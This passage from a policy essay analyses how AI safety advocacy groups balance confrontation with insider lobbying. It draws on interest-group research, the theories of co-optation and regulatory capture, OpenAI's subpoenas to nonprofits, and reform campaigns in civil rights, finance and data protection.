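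ControlAI's record is a poor test of confrontation because the group makes its radical demands courteously. García Martínez advises campaigners to wear a suit, admit when a question is outside their expertise and accept an MP's offer of coffee even when time is short, because people who rush through their talking points seem to be selling something. CeSIA gives similar advice and differs mainly on timing. It often earns an official's trust before raising its main concern, while ControlAI opens with the risk of extinction and expects its honesty to earn trust.

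Alfour has also criticised CeSIA's co-founder for measuring success largely by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Officials mostly cite language they already find acceptable, so a group can score well by asking for things that were going to happen anyway. The objection is fair, but ControlAI's count of signatures has a similar weakness, since a politician risks little by signing a statement.

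### What surveys of interest groups found

Political scientists have studied insider and outsider strategies across many more groups than exist in AI safety. Binderkrantz (2005), in *Interest Group Strategies*, surveyed all of Denmark's national interest groups about four activities: contacting civil servants, contacting parliamentarians, working through the media and mobilising members. Most groups combined direct contact with public pressure, and groups that used one strategy more tended to use the others more too.

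European groups in Brussels behave similarly. The working paper *Voice and access* (Beyers, 2002), which draws on evidence from public officials and interest associations, reports that associations generally combined public campaigns with attempts to join the networks where officials discuss policy. Many of the public campaigns targeted the European Parliament. The published version, *Voice and Access* (Beyers, 2004), reports that the institutional setting significantly affected whether and how groups combined the two approaches. This fits the CeSIA co-founder's view that campaigners should treat parliaments and ministries differently.

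The correlation makes it unlikely that officials routinely shut out groups for going public. But it can't rule out a smaller penalty, because rich groups can afford both lobbyists and press officers. Suppose 100 rich groups and 100 poor ones want to meet a minister. Among the rich groups, 80 campaign in public and 60% of those get a meeting, compared with 80% of the 20 that stay quiet. Among the poor groups, 20 campaign and 10% of those get a meeting, compared with 20% of the 80 that stay quiet. Campaigning reduces the chance of a meeting for both rich and poor groups. Yet 50 of the 100 campaigning groups meet the minister and only 32 of the 100 quiet ones do, because most of the campaigners are rich.

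Groups may start protesting because officials won't meet them, so a protest group's lack of meetings is not necessarily a punishment for protesting. Researchers tested this in an experiment that asked interest groups about a then-hypothetical second wave of COVID-19. When the scenario included severe barriers to reaching officials, groups tended to suspend their lobbying and turn to protest. When it included a greater threat to their interests, they put more resources into both lobbying and public campaigns.

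In Binderkrantz's Danish survey, however, lacking a privileged position did not lead groups to make more use of the media or their members. The two findings may be compatible, because losing access in an emergency is different from never having had it. The Danish groups that relied most on public pressure were those promoting a cause and those competing for members. Public campaigns help such groups recruit and keep supporters, so a protest may have little to do with how officials have treated the organisers.

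The type of group matters in other countries as well. Dür and Mateo (2013), in *Gaining access or going public?*, surveyed national associations in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain, and found that whether a group represented businesses, a profession or citizens strongly influenced its choice of strategy. The differences were largest among well-funded groups. In a later book, Dür and Mateo describe business groups as the typical insiders, with good access to executive institutions, and citizen groups as the typical outsiders. An AI safety group may therefore have less access to a ministry than Google does because it is a citizen group, whatever its tone.

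None of this shows that groups with access get what they want. In *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) combined a large analysis of media coverage with over 200 interviews about 78 EU proposals, and found that neither public pressure nor direct lobbying was inherently more successful. Public pressure worked when the group's position had popular support in the media debate and when the group had allies. By that standard, Encode's broad coalition against federal pre-emption was well suited to public pressure, and a small group campaigning alone for a halt to AI development would be less so.

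### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can make confrontation difficult for a group even when officials don't. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, on Encode and, personally, on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that on the evening of 19 August somebody came to Tyler Johnston's door with papers for the Midas Project, which had earlier produced a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Johnston was the group's founder and only employee.

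OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. It sought their donors' names and every communication that mentioned Elon Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Recipients said it also sought their private communications about SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

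OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal dispute with Musk, who had challenged the company's plan to restructure. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors, according to The Decoder. He also said that having a sheriff serve the papers was standard procedure. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, also described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

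A company fighting a rival in court may reasonably ask whether the rival is paying its critics. That explains the questions about donors and Musk, at least for a group that had taken a side in the case, but not why the company needed private discussions of a California safety bill. According to Particle News, six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. Encode, the Midas Project and a charity called the San Francisco Foundation denied that Musk had funded them.

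The subpoenas hurt small organisations most; a large charity with its own lawyers could have treated them as a nuisance. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of the dispute, and suggested that making a group uninsurable was another way to limit what it could say, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Encode had three full-time employees at the time and was facing one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

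Politer tactics might not have protected these groups. The San Francisco Foundation received its subpoena after leading a petition to California's attorney general, a formal and fairly mild way to object. The recipients had all publicly opposed something OpenAI wanted. A group that sent only private memos would have been harder for the company to notice, but it couldn't have organised a petition.

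Both groups remained active after the subpoenas. SB 53 became law the following month with Encode as a sponsor, and in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the subpoenas, and the story brought both groups a great deal of publicity. But subpoenas like these could still damage the trust that insider work depends on, because a legislator's aide may hesitate to send a campaigner a frank email if the AI company's lawyers might read it a year later.

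### Which kinds of confrontation are risky?

Sometimes officials object to a group's position more than to its conduct. Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025) that a single search would show which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and that this was enough to discredit many safety advocates in a polarised political climate. Policymakers who had missed the fight, he wrote, would ask their aides for a summary. He advised safety groups to save their political capital and avoid another fight like the one in California.

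Encode ignored that kind of advice and helped pass SB 53 within the year, so its part in the fight over SB 1047 hadn't ruined its standing in Sacramento. Leicht may still be right about Washington, where the Trump administration associated AI safety with its Democratic opponents. But a group would have that reputation for supporting SB 1047 at all, even if it had done so politely.

Breaking a confidence is the form of confrontation most likely to lose a group its access, because officials can no longer trust the group with private information. Inaccurate claims are nearly as dangerous, since an official who repeats one in front of a minister is embarrassed along with the group. García Martínez tells campaigners, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers meets this standard well because it is easy to check.

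Personal attacks probably also reduce a group's access, though the evidence for this is mostly common sense. An official can disagree with a group about a clause and still work with it the next day, but if the group has called that official corrupt, even a sympathetic colleague will find it awkward to invite the group back. The lost access may also be hard to detect, because officials rarely say that they have stopped taking a group's calls.

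Criticising a company seems to do little harm to a group's standing with the officials who supervise that company, and may even improve it. Criticising an official decision is riskier, but officials often tolerate it if the criticism is accurate and concerns the decision itself. Corporate Europe Observatory met Commission staff in the same month that it published its attack on the standards process. This shows that a harsh report needn't end all contact, though it doesn't show that the Commission trusted the group.

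A group faces its hardest choice when it learns in confidence that officials are about to weaken a rule. Publishing the draft may save the rule, but the group may never be shown another draft. CeSIA's approach favours keeping quiet in most cases, because there will be other drafts. That is a poor reason if the state would have learned of a stolen model through the rule, as it might have under SB 53's original rule on theft.

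## Does working with regulators weaken a watchdog?

Working with regulators tends to change a watchdog group, but how much it weakens the group depends on the powers and independence the group keeps. A group that stays quiet about a weakened rule so that it can see the next draft has stopped doing a watchdog's job, even if it is still formally independent. Sociologists call this danger co-optation, in which an institution absorbs its critics and blunts their criticism without giving them real influence. A related danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

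### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its farmers

The theory of co-optation comes largely from the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Private power companies were hostile and local leaders suspicious, so the TVA invited local institutions to help run its programmes and called this grassroots democracy.

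Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an agency publicly gives outsiders seats on its boards or committees. They share responsibility for its decisions and make it look legitimate, but have little say in what it does. In informal co-optation, an agency quietly gives real power to outsiders strong enough to threaten it. The TVA did this with the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers. These groups gained control of its farm programme and defended the agency in Washington. In return, the TVA neglected poor tenant farmers and sided against other federal agencies that were trying to help them.

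In Selznick's main example of co-optation, the outsiders changed the agency more than it changed them, although people usually use the term to warn activists. Something similar happened with Europe's Code of Practice. The AI companies could ruin the code by refusing to sign it, and they got better access to the drafters than civil society groups did.

*Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA, re-examines Selznick's account and puts more weight on political conflict, including what it calls "ruthless domination". If the TVA's farm policy resulted from one faction beating another, inviting outsiders in may not have caused it. Likewise, an advocacy group that achieves nothing on a committee may have lost the argument to stronger opponents, as it would have from outside. Selznick also studied only one agency, so his book can't show how often co-optation happens. And the TVA arguably made a good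 bargain, since its farm allies helped protect its electricity programme.

### Do organisations drain a movement's power?

In their 1977 book *Poor People's Movements*, Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the harsher argument that poor people won what they did through mass defiance. They studied unemployed workers in the early Depression, the industrial strikes of the later 1930s, the civil rights movement in the South, and the National Welfare Rights Organization of the 1960s and 1970s. According to P2P Foundation's *Social mobilization vs. the power of disruption*, Piven later summarised their conclusion by saying that poor people "could achieve little" through ordinary elections and lobbying.

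In this account, officials threatened by unrest make concessions and offer the movement's leaders meetings, money and recognition. The leaders know the unrest won't last, so they work on building a permanent organisation with members and offices, which takes effort away from the disruption that won the concessions. Once the unrest ends, officials have no more reason to listen to the leaders, and the organisation loses its influence.

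They may have the order of events wrong in one of their examples. In 1933 Section 7(a) of the National Industrial Recovery Act recognised workers' right to organise and bargain collectively. Massad objects in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* that Congress can't have passed it in response to disruption, because there were very few strikes at the time. Strikes became important afterwards, when the board that handled labour disputes was practically paralysed and the government had to clarify what Section 7(a) meant. Massad's account is encouraging for groups that accepted a vague AI law, because it suggests that confrontation can still strengthen such a law after it passes.

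Piven and Cloward's argument also depends on the power to disrupt, which AI safety groups have never had. Strikers could close a factory, but a thousand people marching past Google's office can't stop the company from training a model. The groups therefore have less to lose by hiring policy staff. Employees of AI companies, whose objections have already cost Leading the Future a large donation, resemble the strikers more closely. If a nonprofit persuaded the most outspoken of those employees to leave for quiet policy jobs, it might weaken the only people in this field who can disrupt a company from within.

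### Environmental groups in four countries

The best evidence on inclusion comes from *Green States and Social Movements* (Dryzek, Downes and colleagues, 2003), which compares environmental movements in the United States, Norway, Germany and Britain from 1970 onwards. American groups could easily lobby Congress and sue federal agencies. Norway went further, giving groups public money and seats on official committees. West German officials largely shut out the environmentalists of the 1970s, many of whom turned to mass protests against nuclear power and then to the new Green Party. British governments consulted some groups but kept them away from important decisions, especially under Margaret Thatcher.

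*The Perils of Political Inclusion*, a chapter of the book by Hunold, Schlosberg and colleagues (2003), describes two ways inclusion changed the groups. They moderated their positions to fit the political mainstream, and they became more bureaucratic, with large full-time staffs, internal hierarchies, and specialists in fundraising and management. Some of this can help a group, which needs people to read draft regulations. But an organisation with a payroll to meet also has more to lose from offending officials or donors.

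The countries' environmental records don't show that letting groups in made policy worse. The United States, which let them in, led around 1970 and was then overtaken by Norway, which also did. Of the two countries that kept groups out, Germany was ahead by the time the researchers wrote, and Britain lagged throughout.

Germany is the best example in favor of staying outside government, because its excluded environmentalists kept their radical aims and built a movement that politicians eventually had to accommodate. British environmentalists were also excluded but didn't achieve the same result. One likely reason is that Germany's electoral system gives seats to any party with 5% of the vote, so German activists had another way into politics, while British activists had to persuade one of the two large parties.

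Dryzek and colleagues put more weight on whether a movement wants something that the state needs anyway. An earlier article, *Environmental transformation of the state* (Dryzek, Hunold and colleagues, 2002), compared environmentalism with two older movements that went from confronting the state to joining its core. Business owners joined when governments came to depend on economic growth, and organised workers joined when governments needed to curb capitalism's instability and inequality to keep the public's consent. The researchers thought environmentalism could follow as environmental protection became tied to those same needs.

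By this reasoning, AI safety groups would gain most from inclusion when their aims match a government's existing interests. Every government wants protection from cyberattacks, so a group that works on preventing them can join an official committee without giving up much. A group that wants to halt AI development would probably have to drop that demand before joining, because governments also want economic growth.

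Four countries are too few to separate the effect of inclusion from those of electoral systems, economies and individual governments, and the rankings keep changing. But the comparison is evidence against a simple rule that groups should stay out. Dryzek and colleagues concluded that environmentalists could transform the state only if they kept confronting it as well as engaging with it.

### Giving a group the regulator's powers

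In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite tried to design a form of inclusion that would make capture harder. They started from the dilemma that regulators cooperate more under conditions that also make capture and corruption easier. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, co-written by Braithwaite, found that regulators were more cooperative if they supervised few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Frontier AI meets at least two of these conditions, because SB 53 reserves its full duties for large frontier developers, and in 2025 there were only five, all in the same industry.

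Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is tripartism, in which a public interest group can see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and sue or prosecute the company if the regulator does not.

They explain the effect with a game between a company and a regulator. In the version below, an AI developer can cooperate, by doing serious safety work beyond what the law requires, or cheat, by doing as little as it can get away with. The regulator can be flexible about technicalities or strict about every rule. The payoffs are invented figures in millions of dollars a year, and the regulator's payoff represents the benefit to the public.

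| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | Developer 8, regulator 8 | Developer 0, regulator 10 |
| Developer cheats | Developer 10, regulator 0 | Developer 4, regulator 4 |

If the regulator and developer meet only once, the developer does better by cheating whatever the regulator does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if the regulator is strict, and 10 instead of 8 if it isn't. The regulator likewise does better by being strict whatever the developer does. They both end up with 4, although they could have had 8 each.

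Repeated dealings can solve this problem. Suppose the regulator starts out flexible, and each year after that is flexible if the developer cooperated the year before and strict if it cheated. This strategy is called tit for tat. A developer that cheats gains 2 this year but loses at least 4 the next, so a developer that expects to deal with the regulator for years will cooperate.

In the game, capture begins when the regulator starts to care about the developer's interests. If it gives them a weight of 30%, being strict with an honest developer is worth 7 to it (70% of 10 plus 30% of 0), less than the 8 it gets from being flexible, so it has no reason to harass a developer that cooperates. Tolerating a cheat is worth 3, less than the 4 it gets from being strict, so it still punishes cheating. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" because a little sympathy for the developer leaves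 everyone better off.

At a weight of 50%, tolerating a cheat is worth 5 to the regulator, so it stops punishing. The developer can now cheat every year and collect 10, while the public gets nothing. Even if the developer has to spend $1.5 million a year on lobbying to make the regulator this sympathetic, it still profits, because cheating brings in an extra $2 million.

If there is also a public interest group with the three powers, it takes the case to court when the developer cheats and the regulator looks away, and the developer's payoff falls to 4. The developer could try to win over the group too, but if that costs another $1.5 million, it will have spent $3 million to gain $2 million. The group therefore makes capture unprofitable without having to sue.

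However, a small nonprofit might cost much less to win over than a regulator. If a grant of $300,000 is enough, the developer spends $1.8 million in total and cheating is profitable again. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the seat and letting members vote out leaders who sell out, with the details of every deal open to all of them. If the developer had to win over two groups at that price instead of one, its costs would rise to $2.1 million, slightly more than it gains by cheating. Some campaigners would also refuse any bribe. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate.

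This remedy works only if rival groups know enough to notice a bad deal. So few people work on AI safety legislation in California that a captured group might have no rival able to interpret the same test results. If the rivals all depended on one donor, the developer would need to influence only that donor.

Companies may fear the opposite problem, a group that sues over everything. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that shutting groups out makes this more likely. A group that can't tell whether the developer is cooperating does better by attacking either way, since its payoff is 10 instead of 8 if the developer is honest and 4 instead of 0 if it isn't. With better information, the group can attack only developers that cheat and preserve worthwhile cooperation. Some groups may therefore be confrontational because officials exclude them, rather than the other way round.

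In practice, weakness in a watchdog seems to be a bigger problem than zealotry. Ayres and Braithwaite describe American workplaces where committees of workers and managers took over much of the routine safety inspection. The two sides agreed quickly on most problems, but when they disagreed, managers sometimes announced what the rules required and the workers gave way. A civil society representative facing a developer's lawyers and engineers could easily give way too.

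Critics also doubt that influence works as it does in the game. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the "subtle and multifarious" influences of interest groups seriously enough. A watchdog's staff may soften without anyone paying them to, because they like the officials they meet or have come to see problems as the officials do. Ayres and Braithwaite partly concede the point, writing that regulators often go easy on companies just to avoid unpleasant fights. They reply that under tripartism, going easy on a company would bring a fight with the group.

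A group may also discipline a regulator without joining it. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* presents an economic model in which activists know less than the regulator and run wasteful campaigns, but can still make society better off by restraining a regulator that the industry has captured.

No AI law described so far gives an advocacy group all three powers. Under SB 53, outsiders can neither see developers' assessments of internal risks nor sue for penalties. The EU's advisory forum gives some groups a seat but no enforcement power. Workplace safety law has gone much further. By the early 1990s, most Australian states let elected union representatives accompany inspectors, read their reports and pursue violations the inspectors had let pass, though the rules varied by state. One state had 14,000 safety representatives and 200 government inspectors. The equivalent in AI might be a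 safety engineer, elected by colleagues, who could see everything a developer sent to the state and take the company to court.

### Who pulls the fire alarm?

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) explains why a system of oversight may depend on outsiders. It compares two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and organised groups complain, and acts when somebody does. Legislators often prefer fire alarms because this lets them avoid wasting time on agencies that are behaving well and take credit for helping whoever complained.

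The same distinction applies to regulators that supervise companies. SB 53 relies mostly on fire alarms because, as ARI pointed out, it includes no systematic way to verify what companies report. The EU's AI Office can also run patrols by commissioning its own evaluations of a model.

Fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody sees the problem, understands it and is willing to complain. This makes co-optation more dangerous than it would be in a system of patrols. If a friendly watchdog decides not to report a violation, officials hear nothing, just as they would if companies were obeying the law. An inspector on patrol might find the violation anyway.

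Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and the shrinking state-level media follow them less closely. California's AI law is probably an exception when a model attacks another company, since that makes news around the world. A missing page in a system card gets much less attention, and so far most public complaints about such omissions have come from the Midas Project, a very small group.

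### Job moves, paid evaluators and shared funders

People who work on AI oversight often change sides, or at least employers. Ziosi and colleagues openly list such moves in the notes to their Carnegie report on implementing SB 53. Of the 18 people named as writers or advisers, six had changed jobs by the time it came out in November 2026:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from Carnegie to Anthropic.
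- Dean Ball went from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to OpenAI.
- Michael Chen went from Oxford University to California's Office of Emergency Services.
- Stephen Clare, who had been independent, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of Carnegie both went to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.
- Marta Ziosi went from an Oxford research programme to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

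Cuéllar's move matters most, because he co-led the panel whose advice shaped SB 53 and now works for a company that the law regulates. The notes contain no sign that he or anyone else softened their advice to get a job. But researchers who know AI companies may be their next employers have a reason to avoid offending them, and readers can't tell which criticisms they left out.

Paid outside evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest, because they need both money and permission from the AI companies whose models they test. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". California's new audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, still let developers decline an audit.

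Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would help only if somebody other than the developer chose the evaluator. Evaluators would still worry about losing future access unless the law guaranteed it.

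To reduce that worry, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked companies in a letter to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. They also asked companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Using several evaluators resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's competition for the group's seat, because an evaluator that hid a problem would risk having a rival report it.

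Shared funders are harder to trace than job moves, since American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names. A watchdog might depend on the same foundation as a think tank that defends the companies, and outsiders couldn't tell. The clearest documented tie is Anthropic's support for Public First, which campaigns for candidates who favour stricter AI rules. In its subpoenas, OpenAI also asked nonprofits about their donors. A watchdog could answer the legitimate part of that question voluntarily by naming its large donors and refusing money from the companies it monitors.

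The main defence of this movement is that few people understand frontier models, and those who do need to share what they know. Evaluating a model properly can take experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety. The Office of Emergency Services has to make sense of the incident reports that developers send it, and Chen had already studied how to do that before joining. A strict ban on changing sides would leave some of these jobs to people who had never worked on AI.

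Reiss (2014) treats whether close ties between an industry and its regulator harm or serve the public as an empirical question. That seems the right approach to job moves into and out of government as well, though the direction matters. An expert who joins the government brings knowledge it lacks, while one who leaves for a developer takes knowledge of how the government investigates. Regulators have traditionally guarded against capture by rotating inspectors between companies, but that would achieve little with five large developers and a handful of qualified staff. A waiting period before officials could work for a company they had supervised would be more practical and still let experts move from universities and nonprofits into government.

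## How did campaigners in other fields adapt after winning a law?

Campaigners in other fields mostly kept up some public pressure after their laws passed, but they also had to learn technical and legal work their campaigns had not required. In finance and data protection, new organisations took on much of that work. Other groups combined protest with negotiation themselves, and the best evidence on how well that works comes from Mississippi in the 1960s.

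### Civil rights groups and the War on Poverty

Mississippi's civil rights activists spent the early 1960s registering voters, boycotting businesses and protesting against segregation. In 1964 President Johnson's War on Poverty gave them a different kind of work. It paid for Community Action Programs, which ran local services for poor people and needed planners and board members. Unlike a bill's sponsor such as Encode, the activists had not written the law behind these programmes, but they cared a great deal about who would control the money.

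*Social Movements and Policy Implementation* (Andrews, 2001) compares poverty programmes across Mississippi's counties from 1965 to 1971 and examines some counties in depth. Counties with a stronger "movement infrastructure", a measure of the local movement's organisations, resources and leaders, received more money for Community Action Programs. At first, local whites tried to set up the programmes before activists could, and kept activists out of the planning. Where the movement was well organised, activists later joined the decision-making bodies and changed what the programmes did.

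According to Andrews and Edwards's summary of the result, local movements had more influence on the programmes when they could both protest and negotiate directly with government agencies. Negotiators could speak for a group when a board was dividing up a budget, and the group's ability to protest gave them more to bargain with.

Banerjee, Young and Schwartz put more weight on disruption. In *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, they examined anti-poverty funding in all 736 counties of eight Southern states between 1965 and 1968. Officials implemented the War on Poverty most fully where Black protest was strongest, and disrupting white-owned businesses worked as well as targeting the government. Elections and officials' good intentions mattered little without an organised movement. Counties where the movement was active received almost 50% more money, according to Jacobin's *How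 Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020).

The two studies' findings are hard to separate, because a well-organised county probably had more protests, more skilled negotiators and more people who could fill in a grant application. But both count against the idea that campaigners should stop applying pressure once a law exists. Exclusion did not always weaken campaigners. *Repression, mobilization, and social policy* (Brown, 2008) found that in Virginia, repression by institutions could unite local movements and help them influence poverty policy.

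The same Mississippi movement had a very different effect on schools. After 1964 the federal government could withhold money from school districts that stayed segregated, so districts submitted desegregation plans. Two civil rights lawyers, Marian Wright and Henry Aronson, warned that many districts were not meeting the conditions of their own plans. The Midas Project now does much the same kind of checking on AI companies. In autumn 1966, counties with sustained activism had an average of 151 Black students in desegregated schools, compared with 32 in counties with no activism (Andrews, 2004, *Local Civil Rights Struggles and School Desegregation*).

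That advantage disappeared when desegregation became compulsory. A Supreme Court ruling in 1969 forced rapid change, and white families founded private academies. *Movement–Countermovement Dynamics and the Emergence of New Institutions* (Andrews, 2002) reports that the number of academies grew dramatically between 1969 and 1971. White resistance was strongest in the counties where activists had been most active, and public schools there were much less desegregated than elsewhere during the 1970s.

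Andrews attributes the contrast mainly to how officials ran the two policies. Federal agencies gave activists some leverage over the poverty programmes, whose community boards were open to challenge. Federal and local officials handled desegregation largely among themselves, which favoured white elites. On desegregation, a movement's earlier confrontations had therefore strengthened its opponents without giving it a place in the process. By this reasoning, an AI group should worry less about its reputation than about whether a law gives outsiders a formal role.

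### Wall Street after the Dodd-Frank Act

Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that includes consumer groups and labour unions, campaigned for the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis. One of the campaign's biggest successes was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency to stop lenders and other financial companies from cheating their customers. *The power of weak interests in financial reforms* (Kastner, 2016) argues that groups with few resources can beat richer opponents if they form a broad coalition and find influential allies inside and outside Congress.

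The Act left many of the details to regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency, was given most of the work on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. It had about 60 rules to write and a staff only 10% larger than at its peak in the 1990s. Just before the bill was signed, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, said financial reform would still be "far from complete" afterwards.

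Better Markets, a nonprofit founded in 2010, specialised in this stage. Its head, Dennis Kelleher, had been a corporate lawyer and a Senate aide. Kelleher (2013) testified that by July 2013 the group had filed more than 130 comment letters on the new rules and held dozens of meetings with regulators. It also filed court briefs supporting the CFTC and other agencies when opponents challenged their rules. Better Markets was openly hostile to Wall Street's lobbyists, but regulators often had reason to welcome its help.

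Better Markets was badly outnumbered. *The Second Half* (Pagliari, 2018) draws on 2,781 letters and records of 1,331 meetings about the derivatives rules between 2010 and 2014. The financial industry sent more than half of the letters and took part in roughly three quarters of the meetings. Among the 20 groups that lobbied most often, Better Markets was the only one from outside finance.

Regulators then narrowed many of the rules, including the one on which companies had to register as dealers in swaps, a common type of derivative, and accept closer supervision. The CFTC first proposed to include any firm that dealt in more than $100 million of swaps a year. BP, Shell and another energy company suggested a threshold of $3.5 billion. Gensler warned of a "BP loophole", but a House committee approved a bill to narrow the definition, with support from both parties. In 2012 the CFTC raised the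 threshold to as much as $8 billion, more than twice what the energy companies had suggested. The threshold was due to fall to $3 billion after five years unless regulators decided otherwise.

Nonprofits accounted for only 3% of the lobbying on that definition, and companies outside finance for 44%. Pagliari argues that regulators gave way when finance and other industries opposed a rule together, and could resist when businesses disagreed. For example, banks did more than half of the lobbying on whether the rules should apply to trades across borders, and regulators extended the rules abroad despite warnings that this would drive business out of the United States. Counting letters and meetings can't prove that unity among businesses decided these outcomes, but if it did, a watchdog might achieve more by winning over one industry than by sending another 50 letters. Nonprofits did this on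 limits on commodity speculation, often lobbying alongside farm businesses that disliked volatile prices.

Opponents also went back to Congress, which in December 2014 largely repealed a rule that would have made banks move some derivatives trading into separate companies. The repeal was part of a $1.1 trillion spending bill, and Citigroup had drafted more than 70 of the repeal's 85 lines. No comment letter to a regulator could have prevented this, and a group that had moved all its staff into technical work would have had no one to lobby Congress against it.

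*Dodd Frank 15 Years Later* (Donner and Taylor, 2025) is Americans for Financial Reform's own assessment of the law. By 2024 the consumer bureau had made companies return $21 billion to customers. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped many of the bureau's enforcement cases and abandoned some of its rules. By one estimate, this had cost consumers at least $18 billion by July. The bureau had brought people a visible benefit, which Patashnik thinks helps a reform last, but it was still vulnerable to a hostile president.

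### Whose comments change a rule?

American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and let anyone comment on it before making it final. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. These comments had more influence when they made up a larger share of the total.

Businesses may do better because they know what a rule would cost and can propose exact wording. They may also have more allies in Congress. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of public campaigns aimed at agencies, found that coalitions were more successful when they mobilised more members of Congress, but that legislators sided disproportionately with private interests. A group may therefore achieve more by persuading a committee chair to call the agency than by persuading 100,000 people to send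 it the same letter.

Later research still gives public interest groups reason to take part. A White House office called OIRA reviews major federal rules before they are final, and lobbyists can make their case there too. In *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), Haeder and Yackee report that rules were likely to change significantly when only business groups lobbied the office. They found no similarly strong effect when only public interest groups lobbied, but there were only a handful of such cases. A public interest group that lobbies OIRA may therefore prevent changes even if its own wording is never adopted.

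Allies also help. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules in response to comments from interest groups, especially coalitions of different types of organisation. An AI safety group's comments on California's incident reports might be more persuasive if a hospital association or an insurer co-signed them.

### Finance Watch in Brussels

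In June 2010, 22 members of the European Parliament signed a petition for a new organisation to counter the financial lobby, according to *Partners in advocacy for financial reforms* (Kastner, 2016). That organisation, Finance Watch, opened a year later. Its staff includes former finance professionals who can understand and answer banks' technical arguments.

*From Outsiders to Insiders* (Kastner, 2017) uses more than 70 interviews to follow three European reforms. The campaign group Finance Watch was most successful with a regulation that required sellers of complicated investments to give customers a short, plain document about the risks. It met Commission officials before they published their proposal and sent members of Parliament mock-ups of the document. All its recommendations appeared in the lead negotiator's draft or in amendments, and several survived into the final law, including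 a warning label for some products. Investment funds, which wanted insurers to follow the same rules as they did, helped Finance Watch.

Consumer groups also won parts of a new mortgage law, but failed to get a strong consumer mandate for Europe's new financial supervisors. The supervisors began work in January 2011, about five months before Finance Watch existed. Finance Watch's absence may have contributed to the failure, though several governments also disliked giving up powers to European bodies. After this defeat, the consumer organisation BEUC complained to the European Ombudsman that the supervisors' advisory groups had too few consumer representatives.

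Kastner's study ends when the laws are signed, so it is better evidence about drafting than about oversight. It shows that officials can want a critical outside group when an industry has lost their trust. After the financial crisis, the Commission's markets department told its staff to stop meeting bankers for a time. AI companies might face similar treatment after a disaster, but a watchdog would need to have expert staff already.

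### noyb and European data protection

In Europe, a new group formed to concentrate on enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies use personal information. Digital-rights groups such as EDRi had lobbied for the regulation, which has applied since May 2018 and allows nonprofits to file complaints on behalf of individuals. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, who had already defeated a data agreement between Europe and the United States in court, co-founded noyb ("none of your business") to file such complaints.

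On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that people do not freely consent to the use of their data if the only alternative is to stop using the service. France's regulator fined Google €50 million within eight months, after complaints from noyb and a French group. The complaints about Facebook and Instagram went to Ireland, where their owner has its European headquarters, and took more than four and a half years.

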